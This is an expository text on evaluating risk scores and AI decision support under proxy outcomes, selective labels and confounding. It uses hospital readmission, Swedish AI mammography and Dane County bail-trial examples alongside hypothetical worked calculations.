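**Construct validity** is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. Researchers can start by checking what the measure leaves out. For example, a count of readmissions to one hospital misses readmissions elsewhere. They can also test whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, predicts the later events it should, and is unrelated to things it should not reflect. Failing one of these tests can expose a bad proxy, but passing them all does not prove that the proxy is right for every group of patients. Consistency between the people recording the data is even weaker evidence, because two clerks may count the same readmissions and both miss the same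 deaths.

**Testing against several outcomes** can reveal a problem that testing against one outcome would miss. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same features, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
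|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, so overall performance would have given little reason to prefer one. The last column shows how much the choice between them mattered. When the manufacturer of the original algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found the same bias. Predicting an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

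This test works only if the second outcome does not share the first one's error. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to show when a second proxy is informative. If group membership affects the second proxy only through the target outcome, then two groups that have the same risk score but differ on this proxy must also differ on the target. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. In the follow-up programme, emergency visits to the same hospital would be a poor second outcome because they also miss people who go elsewhere, so deaths recorded in a national register would be better.

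**Sensitivity analysis** measures how much error it would take to overturn a conclusion. Suppose two nurses each make predictions about the same 1,000 patients, one with the risk score and one without. The nurse with the score matches the record for 820 patients and the other for 800. Correcting a wrong record for a patient on whom they disagree moves one match from one nurse to the other. Eleven such errors in favour of the nurse with the score would reverse the result, and the example's records contain 100 errors. But if every record were equally likely to be wrong, the errors would on average have shrunk a true advantage of 25 patients to 20, and the nurse with the score would still be more accurate. Researchers therefore need to defend an assumption about the pattern of errors as well as their number.

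Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests. They had records of later arrests but not of later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to offending. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the prediction of crime under some assumptions and worsened it under others. The analysis shows which assumption a decision depends on, but not whether that assumption is true.

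**The oracle test** is a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. Researchers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and list what would still be wrong. For the follow-up programme, the list would include the 60 deteriorations that the record misses, the 40 unrelated readmissions, the patient who cares for a disabled child, and the patients who would return whether or not anyone phoned them. The test needs no data and can reveal omitted payoffs as well as measurement error, but it depends on the knowledge of the people doing it and does not show how common each problem is.

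**Agreement among experts** can be a second indication of the right answer, alongside recorded outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes training a model on experts' past decisions where the experts are consistent with each other, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. The method can estimate this consistency even when only one expert assessed each case. On simulated clinical data and real child-welfare data, models trained this way predicted better than models trained on either source alone. The article still calls expert decisions an imperfect source.

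Agreement is good evidence if experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose five doctors review whether each readmission was preventable, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if all five learned to blame patients who stop taking their tablets, they may agree that those patients' readmissions were not preventable, even where a phone call would have helped. Asking more doctors with the same training would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

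Chew and colleagues express this by dividing the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the case + tendency of the person labelling it + circumstances at the time

Averaging many people's labels reduces errors from individual tendencies and passing distractions, but not errors that the case causes in everyone or that come from a tendency everyone shares. In one example, two people make the same mistake when labeling an ambiguous health claim. The specialists' standard in the chest X-ray experiment could also contain shared errors.

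Experts' decisions can also reproduce bias in the advice they received. If the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had used its doctors' enrolment decisions as the right answer, it would have kept most of the disparity in the original score.

### A ladder of outcomes: the Swedish mammography trial

A trial in real work also has to choose a proxy, because the outcome that matters most may take years to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI support. Without AI support, two radiologists read each mammogram. With it, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

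The outcomes form a ladder, with each rung closer to what screening is for.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% | Higher with AI (p = 0.031) |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% lower with AI, not statistically significant (p = 0.41) |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

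Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. But detection can rise without helping patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

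Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a more demanding measure. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear before the next appointment. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. This supports using AI to save radiologists' time without finding many more cancers late, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

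Neither result shows whether fewer women will die. Finding a cancer earlier saves a life only if earlier treatment works better for that woman, and some of the additional cancers may have been just as treatable at the next screening. Fewer large or invasive interval cancers occurred with AI, which would be consistent with a later benefit, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* nevertheless presented the trial as the first evidence that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's authors, was more cautious in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, calling for studies of these women's future screening rounds to establish the long-term benefits and risks.

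## Outcomes that depend on the decision

The 1,000 patients in the last worked example all went home without a place in the follow-up programme. Once a programme is running, an enrolled patient's record also reflects the phone calls and the home visit. Even if the hospital records avoidable deterioration perfectly, nobody knows what would have happened without them. According to D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the evaluation data come from the decision system that researchers want to improve.

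### Giving help and granting opportunities

The potential outcome that a risk score should predict depends on what is being decided. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two settings. In "selective intervention", an organisation helps people who would be at high risk without the help, as when a school offers tutoring to students who are likely to fail. The score should then predict Y(0), the outcome without the help. In "selective opportunity", an organisation grants something people want, such as a loan or release before trial, and tries to avoid a bad result. The score should then predict Y(1), the outcome if the person gets it.

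The follow-up programme helps patients, so its score should predict whether a patient would be readmitted if not given a place, Y(0). A bail score should predict whether a defendant would miss the trial if released, Y(1). Hospital records contain Y(0) only for patients whom nurses left out of the programme, and court records contain Y(1) only for defendants whom judges released. In both settings, the missing outcomes tend to be those of the people earlier decision-makers considered highest-risk.

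Y(0) is enough for finding the patients at greatest risk. Finding those whom the programme would help most also requires Y(1).

### Four problems in past records

**Intervention effects** arise when the decision affects the outcomes (D → Y, Y*). The record then reflects risk after people have received help, as with the patients who stayed at home last March because of phone calls.

**Selective labels** also arise from the arrow D → Y, Y*, but the decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. There is none for detained defendants or refused loan applicants. In child welfare, foster-care placement is observed only for families that staff investigated.

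**Selection bias** requires an arrow into the decision, X → D or Z → D. If judges usually detained people with long criminal records, few such people appear among the released defendants, so a model has little data about them. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that rearrest models perform worse for groups that courts historically denied bail. If the judges selected only on recorded features, researchers can see which cases are scarce in the data and give them more weight.

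**Confounding** requires that Z affect both the decision and the outcome. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but a judge detains one because he seems likely to flee, and the judge is right. The released defendant's outcome then does not reliably show what the detained one would have done if released, and reweighting by recorded features cannot correct for this difference.

If a coin toss had decided every past case, the first two problems would still occur, but the patients without a place would be a representative sample of all patients, and the released defendants would be representative of all defendants. Researchers could then estimate the missing risk from these groups. Selection bias and confounding make that estimate wrong when past decisions were not random.

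### A group that help makes look safe

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same recorded features, the risk of readmission is 40% without the programme and 20% with it. Nurses enrolled 800 of these patients.

| | Patients | Risk | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Not enrolled | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |

A model trained on these records will predict a risk of 24%. Suppose the hospital also discharged 1,000 patients with a milder diagnosis, enrolled none of them, and recorded 300 readmissions. The model will predict 30% for this group and rank it as higher risk than the first group.

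If the hospital follows the ranking, it will move the 800 places to the milder group. Suppose the programme would halve that group's risk too. Under the old arrangement, the two groups had 540 readmissions (240 in the first and 300 in the second). Under the new one, they would have 580 (400 in the first and 180 in the second). Following the model would therefore lead to 40 more readmissions, even though the model matched the hospital's records exactly.

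Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. A better model would predict 40% for the first group, or 400 readmissions, but the file contains only 240, so the model would appear to overestimate the risk. Coston, Mishler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), using 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. Of the two models they tested, the one trained on the observed outcomes appeared better when compared against those outcomes, but the other was better when compared against the true risk without help.

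In the example, researchers could recover the right figure from the 200 patients who were not enrolled, 80 of whom returned, but only if those patients were like the rest. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 patients live alone and have a 60% risk of returning, the other half live with family and have a 20% risk, and the programme halves both risks. The hospital's records do not include living arrangements. The nurses enrol all 500 patients who live alone and 300 of the others.

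The 200 patients left out now all live with family, and 40 of them (20%) return. Researchers would therefore estimate the whole group's risk without help at 20%, half its true value. Among the 800 enrolled patients, 180 (22.5%) return. The programme would appear to increase readmissions slightly if researchers simply compared the two rates, although it halves everyone's risk.

### Scoring participants on past cases

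When participants judge past bail or loan cases, researchers can score only their judgments of defendants who were released and borrowers who were approved, so Green and Chen excluded defendants who stayed in jail. Accuracy on this sample is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases that earlier decision-makers refused.

Suppose a court file contains 1,000 defendants, of whom judges released 700. Participants correctly predict whether 80% of the released defendants returned for trial. Their accuracy on the whole file could be anywhere from 56%, if they would be wrong about all 300 detained defendants, to 86%, if they would be right about all 300. Recruiting more participants would not narrow this range.

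The risk score that participants see usually has the same gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that a model trained on selected cases estimates the chance of an outcome among the people a decision-maker selected, rather than among everyone who faced the decision. In a bail experiment, both the score and the answer key are then based on defendants whom a judge thought safe enough to release, so the score may predict well for them and poorly for everyone else. For some defendants, there may be no comparable people who were released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

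When the past decision was whether to give help, every case has an outcome, but the outcomes of people who were helped don't show what would have happened without help. This can make accurate participants look biased. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. Someone who perfectly predicted which students would fail without a tutor would appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys they flagged were tutored and passed.

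Researchers studying the follow-up programme could avoid this by using patients discharged before it began. Nobody had a place then, so every recorded outcome is Y(0). The researchers would have to assume that patients and ordinary care have not changed much since.

Researchers can also start with complete data and hide part of it. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) built a system that sends each case to either a person or an algorithm. They used datasets in which every correct label was known, but during training they revealed only whether the chosen label was correct. They could then check the system against all the correct labels. This setup is less realistic because choosing a label does not change the correct label.

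### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Researchers using real decisions can take advantage of disagreement between decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced a method for this called contraction, and Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to bail decisions in 2018. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges.

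| | Released | Missed the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 56 |
| Lenient judge's releases, after the model removes the 200 with the highest scores | 700 | 42 |

The researchers begin with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. They remove the defendants with the highest risk scores until 700 remain, which matches the strict judge's release rate. Of these 700, 42 missed their trial, compared with 56 of the 700 whom the strict judge released. Choosing the additional detentions by the model's risk scores therefore worked better than the strict judge's choices, and the researchers did not have to guess what any detained person would have done.

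The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar defendants. The judges must also differ enough in how many people they release, and the choice of judge must affect outcomes only through whether the defendant is released. If the strict judge also ordered closer supervision of the people he released, the supervision could account for part of the difference. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the judge as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

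Contraction also keeps the lenient judge's 100 detentions in place. The model might have released some of those people, but their outcomes are unknown. The figure of 42 therefore reflects the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the model, and the method cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) used related methods to study judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. They compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not count as less accurate. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all judges would have hidden this group, who may have had useful information that the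 algorithm lacked.

Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a lower figure from Ashesh Rambachan's study of New York City judges. He estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The two results are compatible because his figure is a minimum and he did not measure how often judges' overrides beat an algorithm.

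### Estimating risk without help

When a decision gives help, a counterfactual risk model tries to predict Y(0) for everyone. The simplest version learns only from people who received no help. Coston and colleagues set out three assumptions that allow researchers to apply its predictions to the rest:

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person received, and helping one person does not affect another. This could fail in the follow-up programme if enrolling more patients left staff with less time for each call.
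- **Exchangeability:** the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The nurses who noticed which patients lived alone violated this assumption.
- **Positivity:** every kind of case had some chance of receiving no help.

Researchers also need to test the model for the whole population, including people who received help. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, which combines a prediction with a correction. For the average risk without the programme, it is

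average of { s(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − e(X))] × (Y − s(X)) }

where s(X) is the predicted risk without a place and e(X) is the estimated chance of enrolment. The correction is zero for enrolled patients, because 1 − D is zero.

In the first version of the example, the chance of enrolment is 80%, so each patient who was not enrolled represents five patients. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 35% risk of readmission. That gives 350 predicted readmissions among all 1,000 patients and 70 among the 200 who were not enrolled, but 80 of those 200 were readmitted. The correction multiplies the 10 extra readmissions by five and adds the resulting 50 to the predicted 350, giving 400, or the correct 40%.

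If the prediction had been right and the estimated chance of enrolment wrong, the correction would have averaged zero and the answer would still be 40%. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two estimates has to be right. It does not protect against confounding. When the nurses leave out only patients who live with family, the formula returns 20%.

Coston and colleagues applied this approach to more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide whether to investigate. They trained two models to predict whether someone would refer the child again within six months if staff did not investigate. One model learned from all the calls and the other only from calls that staff did not investigate. The results differed across the three methods they used to test the models.

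| Cases and outcomes used in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| All calls, with the recorded outcomes | The model trained on all calls looked better |
| Only calls without an investigation | The models looked about equally good |
| All calls, with a doubly robust estimate | The counterfactual model looked better |

The last test depends on the same exchangeability assumption as the counterfactual model, so it cannot confirm that assumption. Coston and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the data, with over 1,000 features per call, include most of what the staff used. They also found other evidence in decisions that social workers made later. If the county continued to investigate about half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would reject nearly 50% of the cases in which the child was eventually placed outside the home, while the counterfactual model would reject 27%.

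The counterfactual model was also better at ranking investigated cases by likelihood of placement. It scored 62%, compared with 48% for the model trained on all calls and 50% for random ranking. This is useful evidence that the model trained on all calls had mistaken successful help for low risk. However, it relies on social workers to recognise danger, and a model could also agree with their decisions because it had learned their biases.

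The exchangeability assumption is a particular problem for research on human-AI teams. Gao and colleagues also need it to learn from past decisions, and they acknowledge that it rules out experts who have information the algorithm lacks. Their system can therefore benefit from differences in skill, but it cannot safely learn when to defer to a nurse whose advantage is knowing that a patient lives alone.

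### Asking experts about the missing outcome

Experts may be able to judge some of the outcomes missing from the records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling these in where experts agree. For example, if every screener would reject a certain kind of hotline call, researchers record that no harm would have followed. As with proxy outcomes, this fails where the experts share a mistake.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient's death cannot show whether they were right. The study therefore scores predictions in the usual way only for cases that are certain. For uncertain cases, it compares predictions with experts' judgments of what would have happened if treatment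 had continued.

Reporting the two groups separately keeps readers from mistaking a guess for an observed outcome. But the experts may share the treating doctors' pessimism, and a model that made similarly pessimistic predictions would then score well on the uncertain cases.

### Bounds that allow for confounding

Researchers who doubt that the records contain everything relevant can calculate a range of possible answers. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, ask how much the average outcome could differ between selected and unselected people with the same recorded features. For bail, the calculation is

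risk if everyone were released = r + s × δ

where r is the risk among released defendants, s is the share detained, and δ is the difference in risk between detained and released defendants. Assuming no confounding sets δ to zero, and assuming nothing allows it to take any possible value.

The strict judge detained 300 people and released 700, of whom 8% missed the trial. For simplicity, all defendants in the table have the same recorded features.

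| Assumption | Risk among the 300 detained | Risk if all 1,000 were released |
|---|---|---|
| Detained and released defendants are equally risky | 8% | 8% |
| Detained defendants are one to three times as risky | 8% to 24% | 8% to 12.8% |
| Both judges received the same mix of defendants | 11% to 45% | 9% to 19% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 5.6% to 35.6% |

The third row comes from the lenient judge's cases. Of those 1,000 people, 90 are known to have missed the trial, and at most 100 more would have. If the strict judge received the same mix, between 90 and 190 of his 1,000 defendants would have missed the trial if released. He released 56 of them, which leaves 34 to 134 among the 300 he detained. In this example, the two judges' records therefore rule out the assumption in the first row.

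Rambachan and colleagues also show how to use a second outcome that is available for everyone. A bank cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, but it may know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Card defaults are informative if they match loan outcomes equally often for approved and refused applicants. This assumption concerns missing data and is separate from the measurement error in using card defaults as a proxy.

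Many older methods instead require researchers to assume a limit on how strongly an unobserved factor could have influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this limit is hard to judge when people made the decisions. In lending, the final result depends on both the bank's offer and whether the applicant accepts it.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions substantially changed which applicants appeared to be high-risk. In an analysis that ignored confounding, an existing credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They report how much confounding it would take to eliminate this difference, so someone who knows the bank can judge whether that much is plausible.

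Recent work has extended this approach from estimating risk to choosing a policy:

- *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers which children should attend Head Start, an American preschool programme for disadvantaged families. Assuming no confounding, the best simple rule sent no child there. Allowing for confounding produced a rule that directed the programme to a disadvantaged group. The reversal shows how much the recommendation depends on the assumption, though it does not establish which rule is better for the children.
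- *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) tests methods on simulated data with a hidden factor. As that factor's influence on past treatment grew from zero to the strongest level tested, the calibration error of a standard weighting method rose from 0.06 to 0.25.
- *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It gives a range when decision-makers saw more than the records contain. To get a single answer, it has to assume that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

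### Comparing two policies directly

A range for each policy can be too wide to show which is better. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) reduce the uncertainty in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* by calculating a range for the difference between the policies. If neither policy would select a case, both are right or both are wrong about it, so its missing outcome cannot affect the difference in accuracy.

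Suppose 1,000 people applied for a loan, and researchers compare the lender's past decisions with a model's recommendations. A decision counts as right if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

| | Applicants | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 650 | Outcomes known |
| Only the lender approves | 50 | 30 repaid, 20 defaulted |
| Only the model approves | 30 | Outcomes unknown |
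| Neither approves | 270 | Outcomes unknown |

The lender was right about 30 of the 50 applicants whom only it approved, and the model was right about the other 20, so the model is 10 correct decisions behind. If all 30 applicants whom only the model approves would repay, it gains 30 and finishes 20 ahead. If all would default, it finishes 40 behind. The difference in accuracy is therefore between −4 and +2 percentage points. Calculating a separate range for each policy and then subtracting would give −31 to +29 points, because the 270 applicants whom neither approves would count as uncertain twice.

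The narrower range still includes zero, so these records are not enough to determine which policy is more accurate. Further assumptions, such as that applicants were randomly assigned to loan officers, could narrow the range more. The method is most useful when the two policies usually agree. It does not narrow the range for the share of approved applicants who repay, because that calculation already excludes applicants whom neither policy approves.

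The same reasoning could improve an experiment with people. Researchers could show participants the refused applicants as well as the approved ones, and ask for an answer before and after showing the AI's advice. If the advice changes a participant's answer for only 30 of 300 refused applicants, the missing outcomes can raise or lower the measured effect on accuracy by at most 30 cases in 1,000. An experiment that leaves out the refused applicants cannot show how often the advice would have changed participants' answers about them.

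## Randomised advice in real decisions

Researchers can find out whether advice reduces a judge's errors, even without outcomes for detained defendants, if they control which cases come with advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and five colleagues, final version September 2025) explains how. The judge decides every case as usual, and random assignment (T) determines whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The researchers record each decision and, for released defendants, what happened afterwards.

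The judge can err by releasing a defendant who then fails to appear in court (a missed case) or by detaining one who would have appeared (a needless intervention). Because of selective labels, researchers can count the missed cases but not the needless interventions.

### How the unknown total cancels

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it. Let N be the number of defendants in each group who would appear in court if the judge released everyone.

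| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 | −50 |
| Released and failed to appear (missed cases) | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Released and appeared (correct releases) | 560 | 540 | −20 |
| Detained but would have appeared (needless interventions) | N − 560 | N − 540 | +20 |

The last row follows from the definition of N. Everyone who would appear is either a correct release or a needless intervention, so

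needless interventions = N − correct releases

Nobody knows N, but it describes the defendants and not the judge's decisions. Random assignment therefore makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, and it cancels:

(N − 540) − (N − 560) = 20

With advice, the judge makes 30 fewer errors of one kind and 20 more of the other, a net reduction of 10.

The total number of errors remains unknown. If N is 600, the judge makes 180 errors without advice and 170 with it. If N is 800, the totals are 380 and 370. Measures that divide by N also remain unknown, such as the share of reliable defendants whom the judge detains.

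Researchers can calculate the difference in error rates by giving each case a score of 1 if the defendant went free and failed to appear, −1 if the defendant went free and appeared, and 0 if the judge detained the defendant. The average score is −0.42 without advice and −0.43 with it. The difference of −0.01 means 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with advice.

A difference this small is hard to detect. With 945 cases in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 38,000 cases in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjusted for defendants' recorded features.

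### Unequal costs

Adding the two kinds of error together treats a missed hearing and a needless detention as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead let a needless intervention cost ℓ times as much as a missed case. In the example,

change in cost = −30 + 20ℓ

| Cost of a needless intervention, relative to a missed case | Change in cost per 1,000 cases | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
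| 0.5 | −20 | Better decisions |
| 1 | −10 | Better decisions |
| 1.5 | 0 | No difference |
| 2 | +10 | Worse decisions |

Two people who accept the same data can therefore disagree about whether the advice helped. Researchers can report the range of cost ratios for which each conclusion holds without having to settle the disagreement.

The loss ratio also determines whether more lenient decisions are scored as more accurate. Let ℓ be the loss from detaining a defendant who would have returned, relative to the loss from releasing one who fails to appear. For a defendant whose risk of failing to appear is p, release has an expected loss of p and detention has an expected loss of ℓ(1 − p). Release is better when p is below ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which is 50% when the two losses are equal. In a court where most defendants would return, advice that only makes the judge more lenient will usually reduce the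 number of errors, even if it does not help the judge identify which defendants would return.

### What the method assumes

The method requires three things:

- **Random assignment.** Whether the judge sees the advice must be unrelated to the defendant, at least among defendants with the same recorded features, and every case must have some chance of either condition.
- **No effect outside the decision.** The advice may change the outcome only by changing what the judge decides. It would break this rule if the judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant behaved differently as a result.
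- **No interference between cases.** Advice in one case must not change the decision in another.

The method does not require exchangeability, the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The judge may use any private information, because N includes defendants whom the judge had unrecorded reasons to detain.

### The Dane County bail trial

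Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score used in dozens of American jurisdictions. The PSA is based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed hearing and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

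*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which only even-numbered cases came with a printout of the PSA. The decision-makers were court officials called commissioners, one of whom heard the overwhelming majority of cases. Everyone in court could see the case number, and the software blocked printing for odd-numbered cases. No official could think of a way to manipulate the numbering.

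The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The October 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the numbers used to compare decisions with recommendations.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
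| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Agreement with the PSA rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the advice influenced decisions. But the judge set 705 signature bonds in each group. The advice changed who received cash bail but left the number of recipients almost unchanged, so the judge could make fewer errors only by choosing better between defendants.

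With a new arrest as the outcome, the advice made no significant difference to missed cases, needless bail or total errors, either overall or within the racial and gender groups examined. The earlier version also found no significant difference for missed hearings or new violent crime. These results do not rule out a small gain, which would take many cases to detect.

The researchers also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best simple rule was to show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were relatively high. They estimated that this would reduce the error rate by only one percentage point.

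### Why the algorithm alone is harder to judge

No defendant's bail depended on the algorithm alone, so the trial has no third group to compare. Researchers can still compute what the algorithm would have recommended in every case, but the comparison is difficult for defendants whom it would have released and the judge detained.

In the example, suppose the algorithm would detain 60 of the 700 people whom the judge released without advice. Of these, 20 failed to appear and 40 appeared, so following the algorithm would avoid 20 missed cases but add 40 needless interventions, a net increase of 20 errors. Suppose it would also release 50 people whom the judge detained. If all 50 would have appeared, the algorithm would make 30 fewer errors than the judge overall. If none would have, it would make 70 more. The other 250 detained people do not affect the comparison, because the judge and the algorithm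 agree about them.

The cases with advice can narrow this range. The algorithm would release 690 of every 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge released 640 of those 690, and 520 appeared. Suppose that with advice the judge released 630 of the 690, a slightly different group, and 530 appeared. Then at least 530 of the 690 would appear if released, so at least 10 of the 50 unknown defendants would have appeared. The algorithm can now make at most 50 more errors than the judge.

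In the Dane County cases decided without advice, the unknown group is the 89 defendants for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail. Each could count for or against the PSA, so the range for the difference in error rates is initially about 19 percentage points wide. The researchers narrowed it using the other group and defendants' recorded features.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judge, while the number of missed cases did not differ significantly. They summarise this as worse classification performance, but whether the PSA did worse overall depends on how the two errors are weighted. The data favoured the judge only if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed case, and were inconclusive if the two were equally bad. The data did not favour the PSA at any ratio between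 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same information about each defendant, would also have imposed more needless bail than the judge.

Part of this result reflects where the county set the threshold. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the judge set it for 25%. A tool that recommends bail more often will usually impose more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and an algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County comparison is still useful to a county deciding whether to follow the recommendations as they stand, but it does not show that the judge was better at identifying risky defendants.

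### Advice that bypassed the decision

Random assignment cannot guarantee that advice affects outcomes only through the bail decision, although Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees all their assumptions. The trial's own documents give reasons to doubt this assumption.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, notes that both lawyers received the printout and that defendants knew they were in a study. The lawyers' access is harmless if it affected only the arguments they made to the judge. But according to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, so defendants could learn that their case had come with advice. This matters only if this knowledge changed their later behaviour.

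Supervision after release is a more serious problem. Some defendants had to report to a pretrial services office, and commissioners rarely specified how closely it should supervise them. The office used the supervision level the tool recommended if the case had a printout, and its own judgment otherwise. The advice could therefore change a defendant's behaviour even when the bail decision stayed the same.

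This could reverse a conclusion. In the example, suppose the supervision recommended by the tool persuaded 20 of the 650 released defendants to attend hearings they would otherwise have missed. With ordinary supervision, 130 would have failed to appear and 520 would have appeared. The judge's changed decisions alone would then have led to 30 more errors, with 10 fewer missed cases and 40 more needless interventions. Researchers who overlooked the supervision would instead report 10 fewer errors, because they would count each of the 20 extra appearances twice, once as a missed case avoided and once as a correct release.

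Nobody has shown that supervision had an effect of this size in Dane County. A future trial could prevent the problem by setting supervision the same way for both groups, or by treating bail and supervision as one decision.

### The completed trial

The trial stopped assigning cases at the end of 2019, and researchers followed defendants for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The PSA again changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when he did not.

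The PSA barely changed outcomes for defendants. They had at least one new arrest or citation in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly. These comparisons measure what happened to defendants, not how many errors the judge made, so they do not replace the interim estimates of accuracy.

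Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail may also have deterred very few people. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail.

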